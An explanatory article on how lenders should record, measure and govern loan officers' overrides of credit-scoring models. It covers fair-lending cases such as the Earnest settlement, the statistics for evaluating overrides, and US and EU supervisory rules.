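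A model trained on past approvals instead of repayment records learns whom the officers approved, not who repaid. Suppose officers approved 70% of one group and 50% of another, although both were equally likely to repay. A model that imitates them can reproduce the gap without seeing which group an applicant belongs to, because other facts about applicants differ between the groups. If the lender then tests the model against the officers' decisions, the model will look very accurate despite the gap.

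The office also objected to the model's use of the average default rate among borrowers from the applicant's college. It alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White ones to be refused or offered worse terms. An applicant with a spotless record can be refused a loan because former students of the same college defaulted on theirs. The office also alleged that staff made arbitrary assessments, that refusal notices were inaccurate and that a rule automatically rejected people because of their immigration status. Mondaq's *Massachusetts AG Settles With Student Loan Lender on AI-Based Fair Lending Violations* adds that the company's override processes allegedly lacked appropriate oversight.

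Earnest denied the allegations and settled without admitting them, according to Ballard Spahr's *Massachusetts AG Reaches Settlement With Student Loan Company Earnest Operations LLC*. No court has therefore decided whether they were true. The company agreed to stop using the college default rate and the immigration rule, to write policies for its use of AI, and to report regularly to the attorney general's office.

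### Disparate impact in US law

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating similar applicants differently because of race or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without a sufficient business reason. The complaint about the college default rate concerned disparate impact.

Federal regulators have been moving away from disparate impact. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed to state in Regulation B that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) doesn't allow disparate-impact claims. The amended regulation took effect on 21 July 2026 and changed the rules on discrimination claims, among other things. Mortgages also come under the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that disparate-impact claims are allowed under that law. Regulators can't overturn that ruling,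 though they can stop bringing such cases.

State law can still apply, as the Earnest settlement shows. Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* describes the settlement as the latest example of states acting while federal enforcement shrinks. A lender that operates in several states therefore has good reason to keep testing its models for unequal effects, whatever federal examiners ask for.

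The federal change matters less for overrides. An officer who makes exceptions for White applicants but not for similar Black applicants is engaging in disparate treatment. ECOA still prohibits this, even if the officer sincerely believes that race helps predict default.

### Reviewers who agree with everything

Loan officers paid for lending volume have a reason to override refusals. Reviewers with a long queue and no bonus are tempted to agree with the model so they can move on to the next file.

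There is little evidence from real lending that reviewers automatically agree with the system, and some evidence suggests the opposite. Staff at the African bank approved most of the applicants the system recommended refusing, and Gaudeul and colleagues found more aversion to the AI's advice than blind trust in it. The clearest evidence of people accepting wrong advice about loans comes from a laboratory study by He and colleagues, in which participants often gave up correct answers they had already recorded. Asking reviewers for a first opinion therefore evidently doesn't stop them from accepting wrong advice.

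Ordinary working conditions may well make the problem worse than it was in the laboratory. At a careful lender, an override requires a document, a written reason and perhaps a second signature, while agreeing with the model takes one click. The controls that prevent bad overrides therefore also discourage good ones. A lender can reduce the pressure to agree by asking reviewers to name the document they checked when they accept the model's decision, and by not judging them on the number of files they finish.

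The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the body that coordinates national financial authorities, suggests performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions. It also suggests systems that display a confidence level for an output or prompt people for feedback in particular situations. For AI agents, it recommends investigating people who consistently approve the system's recommendations without changes. These good-practice suggestions are sensible, but no one has tested them on loan officers.

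A reviewer who always agrees with the model may be careless, or may have seen few errors. Suppose 5% of files contain an error that a careful reviewer would always find. The chance of such a reviewer agreeing with the model 100 times in a row is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so a perfect record of agreement is a strong warning sign. If only 1% of files contain an error, the chance is 37%, and the same record is weak evidence of carelessness. The lender needs to estimate the error rate, by planting errors or having a random sample of files read a second time, before judging the reviewer.

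### Accountability or a person in every decision

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in May 2026, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important than having a person in each decision. The article is about generative AI, not credit scorecards. Firms had already told the Bank in February that familiar controls were under strain as generative and agentic systems moved into their core processes, according to *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026).

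A lender with 10,000 applications a day would need 50 employees to give each file two minutes, and so short a review encourages them to agree with the model. Responsibility also becomes unclear, because if an officer has clicked "approve" on every loan, the executive who chose the model can blame the officer, who can in turn blame the model.

The consultation report that the Financial Stability Board published in June still includes individual review. It lists human approval of every decision as one option, for situations where accuracy matters more than speed, and gives an appeal against an AI-enabled loan refusal as an example of another form of oversight. According to the report, institutions and individuals remain accountable even where machines do most of the monitoring.

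The case for reviewing individual files is strongest when the facts are ambiguous. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, concluded from a case study of credit lending that human judgement is indispensable in such cases. An accountable executive may know that the model's default rates are right on average without knowing that one applicant paid off a card last week. In the EU and the UK, that applicant also has a legal right to ask for human intervention, which executive accountability cannot replace.

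The US bank's experiment supports both sides. Defaults rose when officers stopped acting on what they had learned in interviews, which suggests that their judgement of individual cases had kept out bad loans while they earned a fixed salary. But the officers seemed to like the bonus scheme, and it was the bank's risk managers who got it stopped, after a year. They managed this because they checked the default rates every month and could take the problem to people with the power to end the scheme.

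## Record overrides and measure their results

The US bank's risk managers noticed the damage from the bonus scheme in the overall default rate, but bad overrides rarely show up there. If a lender makes 6,000 loans and 120 of them are overrides, doubling the default rate on those 120 from 10% to 20% adds 12 defaults to a total of about 250, which looks like bad luck. The lender has to track overrides separately, which means saving some facts on the day of the decision.

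### What to save for each file

The record for the applicant with the paid-off card might look like this (the details are invented).

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Scorecard 4.2 |
| Inputs | All values used, including a card balance at 85% of the limit, from the bureau file of 20 April |
| PD, cut-off and automatic decision | 14%, 10.7%, decline |
| Why a person read the file | The applicant asked for a review |
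| Officer's own estimate of the PD | 9% |
| Final decision | Approve |
| Reason, from a fixed list | Documented change of circumstances |
| Evidence | Bank statement showing the card paid off from savings on 3 May |
| Reviewer and second signature | Officer 17, none needed |
| Time spent | 11 minutes |
| Outcome | Added later: repaid or defaulted, and the profit or loss |

By the time the outcome is known, the lender may have replaced the model and moved the cut-off, and the bureau's file will have changed many times. Running the application again would give a different probability of default from the one the officer saw. The AI Act will require lenders to keep logs for six months, which is too short to measure the results of overrides, but a lender needs a legal ground to keep refused applicants' data any longer.

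The lender should save the same details when a reviewer agrees with the model. Otherwise it can't tell whether a reviewer's overrides came from 50 files or 500. It should also mark overridden loans in the reference data, so whoever builds the next model knows an officer picked those borrowers using facts the model won't have.

A fixed list of reasons makes overrides easy to count, and the written note captures details the list leaves out. If half of the overrides are recorded under "other", the list should be revised.

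### Calculate the override rates separately

The low-side override rate is the share of applicants below the cut-off whom officers approve. In 1997 the OCC defined the high-side rate as the share of applicants above the cut-off whom officers decline. If 6,000 of 10,000 applicants score above the cut-off and officers decline 90 of them, the high-side rate is 1.5%. A combined rate would hide differences like the one at the African bank, where staff overrode most of the refusals the system recommended but very few of the approvals.

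No official figure separates a normal override rate from an excessive one. A reader who asked the compliance site BankersOnline about a rumoured 10% limit was told that OCC examiners reportedly used it but that it wasn't in their written procedures. According to the OCC's guidance, a reasonable level depended on the product, whether the score determined the decision or only informed it, and how recently the bank had moved to automated decisions.

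A high override rate can mean that the model suits the applicants badly, that officers distrust it, or that someone is pressing them to lend. A rate near zero can mean that the model is good, but also that reviewers are agreeing automatically, that an override takes too much paperwork, or that nobody has the authority to make one. A lender can't tell which explanation is right from the rate alone. Planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them helps explain a rate near zero, and checking how the loans performed helps explain a high one.

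To compare officers, the lender should divide each officer's overrides by the number of files they read. If one review in five leads to an approval, an officer's approvals in 100 files will usually range from 12 to 28 by chance alone. The comparison is fair only if officers receive similar files, which is a good reason to assign files at random.

For groups of applicants, the lender needs two rates. Suppose 3,000 people from one group and 1,000 from another fall below the cut-off.

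| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Below the cut-off | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Reviewed | 300 (10%) | 50 (5%) |
| Approved after review | 105 (35% of reviews) | 15 (30% of reviews) |
| Low-side override rate | 3.5% | 1.5% |

The smaller group's override rate is less than half the larger group's, mostly because its members get half as many reviews. Officers treat both groups' files fairly similarly when they review them. Training officers would do little about the difference in reviews, so the lender should look at how people learn that they can ask for a review.

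### Test 500 approvals against the model's forecast

Suppose officers have approved 500 applicants whom the model gave a PD of about 14%. All the loans are at least a year old, and 45 borrowers have defaulted. If the model had been right about these people, the lender should have expected

500 × 0.14 = 70 defaults

with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.14 × 0.86) = 7.8. The result is 3.2 standard deviations below that, which chance would produce less than once in 1,000 tries. The observed default rate is 9%, with a 95% interval of

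9% ± 1.96 × √(0.09 × 0.91 / 500) = 6.5% to 11.5%

So the borrowers did better than the model predicted, but whether the overrides made money depends on which reviews the lender counts as a cost. The table gives the expected profit per loan at the middle and both ends of the interval.

| True default rate | Before review costs | After 40 for this review | After 200 for five reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
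| 6.5% | 236 | 196 | 36 |
| 9% | 96 | 56 | −104 |
| 11.5% | −44 | −84 | −244 |

If each review costs 40, the default rate must be 10% or less for the loans to avoid a loss. The best estimate is a gain of 56 per loan, but 10% is well inside the interval for the default rate, so the lender hasn't shown that the overrides make money. If officers read five files for every one they approved, the best estimate is a loss. The first column applies to reviews that the law requires, because the lender must pay for those even if it never changes a decision.

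More loans would narrow the interval, but slowly. If the true rate is 9%, the lender needs about 3,150 overrides to bring it to one percentage point either side. At 120 overrides a month, that takes more than two years, plus a year to see the outcomes. By then the lender may well be using a different model.

### Check whether the model was too pessimistic

The model may overstate risk around the cut-off, which would also explain the 45 defaults. If all the applicants it puts at 14% really default at a rate of about 9%, the officers could have done just as well by choosing among them at random.

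The 500 loans earned the same amount either way, but what the lender should do next depends on the explanation. If the officers chose well, the lender should keep paying them to read files. If the model is wrong, the lender should recalibrate it and approve applicants like these automatically, which saves the cost of the reviews and reaches people whose files no officer opened.

Default rates on loans the system approved by itself give a first indication of whether the model overstates risk. If borrowers with a predicted probability of default (PD) of 10% have been defaulting at about 6.4%, the model overstates their risk by about 56%, and it probably does the same for applicants on the other side of the cut-off.

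The lender can get better evidence by approving a random sample of 400 applicants with a PD of 14%. If 56 of them default, the model's 14% estimate was right. The borrowers chosen by officers then defaulted less often by five percentage points, with an interval of about one to nine points, which is good evidence of skill. If only 36 default, the rate is 9% and the officers did no better than random selection. The sample would cost the lender an expected 73,600 if the model is right.

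The random approvals have to come from the same pool as the overrides. If all 500 borrowers had asked for a review, they may have been safer than people who didn't ask, regardless of the officer's judgment. The lender should then choose its random approvals from the people who asked.

If officers record their own estimate of the PD, the lender can also compare the observed default rate with the PDs before and after the override. A bank suggested a version of this test in a question that EBA (2019) published with an answer. If the officers had put these 500 borrowers at 5% on average, the observed 9% would lie between their figure and the model's 14%, so they would have been right to lower the estimate but would have lowered it too far. An officer who regularly does this will approve some applicants who should stay refused.

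### Be slow to rank individual reviewers

Some officers are probably better than others at overriding the model, which is a reason to break the 500 loans down by officer. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, examines judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Bail decisions are very different from consumer credit decisions, but a lender's average over all officers could hide a similar split.

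A few overrides per officer are too few to show reliably whose judgment is better. If 20 equally good officers each made 25 overrides with a true default rate of 9%, about two officers would have no defaults and one or two would have five or more, a rate of at least 20%. A manager would probably praise the former and discipline the latter, although the difference was due to luck. With so few loans, it makes more sense to read the files behind an officer's defaults and check whether the evidence available at the time supported each decision.

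### Find out what happens when officers refuse

None of this works for high-side overrides, where officers refuse applicants the model would approve, because the lender sees repayment outcomes only for loans it makes (the selective labels problem). If the model gave 500 refused applicants a PD of 6%, the officers were right only if the true figure was above 10.7%, and the lender can't determine that from its own records.

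Reject inference can't settle it either, because it relies on recorded facts and the officer refused because of something that wasn't recorded. Such methods can still help a lender set its acceptance rate. *Fighting Sampling Bias* reports a profit improvement of about 8% from allowing for missing outcomes in that decision.

The most direct method is a lottery in which the system approves a random share, say one in three, of the applicants whom an officer wants to refuse but the model would approve. If 12 of 200 such borrowers default, the rate is 6%, with an interval of roughly 3% to 10%, and the officers have been turning away profitable customers. If 40 default, the rate is 20% and the officers were right, but the test has cost the lender an expected 104,000. The lottery should exclude cases of suspected fraud and applicants whose documents show that they can't afford the loan. The remaining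 loans are easier to defend than random approvals below the cut-off, because the model has already approved these applicants.

A lender that won't run a lottery can assign files to officers at random and compare strict officers with lenient ones. Suppose two officers each receive 1,000 applicants whom the model would approve, with an average probability of default of 8%.

| | Lenient officer | Strict officer |
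|---|---|---|
| Refused | 20 | 100 |
| Approved | 980 | 900 |
| Defaults | 78 | 74 |

Applicants were assigned at random, so both officers started with similar groups. The stricter officer refused 80 more applicants and avoided only four more defaults, so those 80 would have defaulted at a rate of about 5%. By refusing them, the officer gave up an expected 320 per applicant.

Two officers with 1,000 files each couldn't establish this, because a difference of four defaults could easily be chance. Each side of the comparison would need about 26,000 files to distinguish a 5% default rate among the extra refusals from the break-even rate of 10.7%. Only a large lender that pools files from many strict and many lenient officers would have enough.

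The comparison also assumes that the strict officer would refuse everyone the lenient one refuses, and that the officers don't change the loans in other ways, such as offering different amounts. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) notes that most such studies of judges also assume that a person's tendency to follow the algorithm is fixed. That tendency may vary. The Chinese loan officers made worse decisions in busy hours and around holidays, and the comparison will be less reliable if an officer's strictness changes from day to day.

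Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues used this kind of assignment at a high-cost consumer lender in the UK for *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*. They measured the profit on applicants who only just got a loan, and found significant bias against immigrants and older people. The bias appeared under the lender's preferred measure of long-run profit, but not under the short-run measure it used to judge its examiners. The record should therefore include the final profit or loss as well as any default, because a lender that looks only at the first few months could miss such bias.

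The cheapest evidence about applicants whom officers refused is how they repaid other lenders. The lender would compare them with approved borrowers who had the same PD. If the two groups defaulted equally often on their debts to other lenders, the officers' reasons probably didn't predict much. This evidence is indirect, as it is for applicants the model declined.

### Decide what to change

The lender should decide in advance which results will lead to which changes, because once the results are in, it is easy to find reasons to delay.

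| Result | Likely explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides and random approvals with a PD of 14% both default at 9% | The model overstates risk | Recalibrate the model |
| Overrides default at 9%, random approvals at 14% | Officers know something useful | Keep their authority, and try to give the model the same information |
| Both default at 14% | Officers can't pick the better risks | Narrow the grounds for approval |
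| Applicants whom officers wanted to refuse default at 6% | Officers refuse good borrowers | Restrict their authority to refuse |
| The PDs are right, but a default now costs 6,000 | The loan has become less profitable | Lower the cut-off from 10.7% to 9.1% |

If the estimated probabilities of default (PDs) are wrong, changing the cut-off compensates for the error at only one point on the scale. The error still affects the lender's other uses of the PDs, such as setting interest rates. People often change the cut-off first because it is the easiest thing to adjust.

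If reviewers cited a recently paid card in 150 of the 500 successful overrides, the lender should find a way to give the model more recent balances. Overrides should continue for information that will never fit into a data field.

Even if the figures show that officers choose badly, a lender in the EU or the UK still needs someone who can reverse a refusal on request. It could give that job to a senior reviewer who requires stronger evidence.

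### US supervisors have dropped their advice on overrides

Until April 2026, US banks had fairly clear advice on overrides. In its 1997 guidance, the OCC expected management to track overrides by reason, measure how the loans performed, and phase out overrides "not demonstrated to be effective". The 2011 interagency guidance, SR 11-7, applied the same idea to models of every kind. According to the copy published by FDIC (2024), banks should evaluate the reasons for overrides and analyse their performance. A high override rate, or overrides that consistently improve on the model, is "often a sign that the underlying model needs revision or redevelopment".

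On 17 April, the OCC rescinded both documents, along with its handbook on model risk. The FDIC withdrew its adoption of the 2011 text the same day, according to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The replacement from the Federal Reserve and the other two agencies doesn't mention overrides. The closest passage recommends comparing outcomes with predictions to assess the quality of expert judgement, but it concerns judgement in a model's design, not an officer's decision to approve an individual refused applicant.

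Banks can still follow the old advice, and they have a practical reason to, because without records they will find it hard to answer fair-lending examiners' questions about their exceptions.

### EU capital rules still require the analysis

EU law is stricter, but only for banks that use their own models to calculate capital. Article 172 of the Capital Requirements Regulation (*Regulation (EU) No 575/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2013) requires these banks to document when staff may override a rating and who approved each override. They must also analyse how the overridden loans perform, including the results of each person responsible. Under Article 174, human judgement must take into account all relevant information that the model left out, and the bank must document how it combines that judgement with the model's results. The ECB (2026) still relies on Article 174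 in its June supervisory guide when it asks for users of machine-learned models to have adequate skills.

The EBA's *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017), which the EBA lists as in force, set out what banks should record and measure. (LGD, or loss given default, is the share of a loan that the bank loses when the borrower defaults.) Banks should record the size, reason and date of each override, and who made and approved it. They should set a maximum override rate for each model, and improve the model if overrides are frequent. They should also compare the model's performance before and after overrides, and act if the overrides have made its predictions significantly worse.

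The guidelines limit how far staff may lower a borrower's estimated risk but not how far they may raise it. That makes sense for capital, where the danger is that a bank holds too little, but it can disadvantage applicants. The guidelines generally expect a bank to use the same probability of default (PD) for capital and for lending decisions, so an officer who cautiously raises an applicant's PD from 8% to 12% also moves them across the cut-off.

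These rules also define an override differently, as a change to a borrower's rating. An officer who approves the applicant with the paid-off card may make the loan without changing the 14%, and a bank that logs only rating changes would miss that decision. The required analysis also excludes applicants whom officers refused, because it covers loans on the bank's books.
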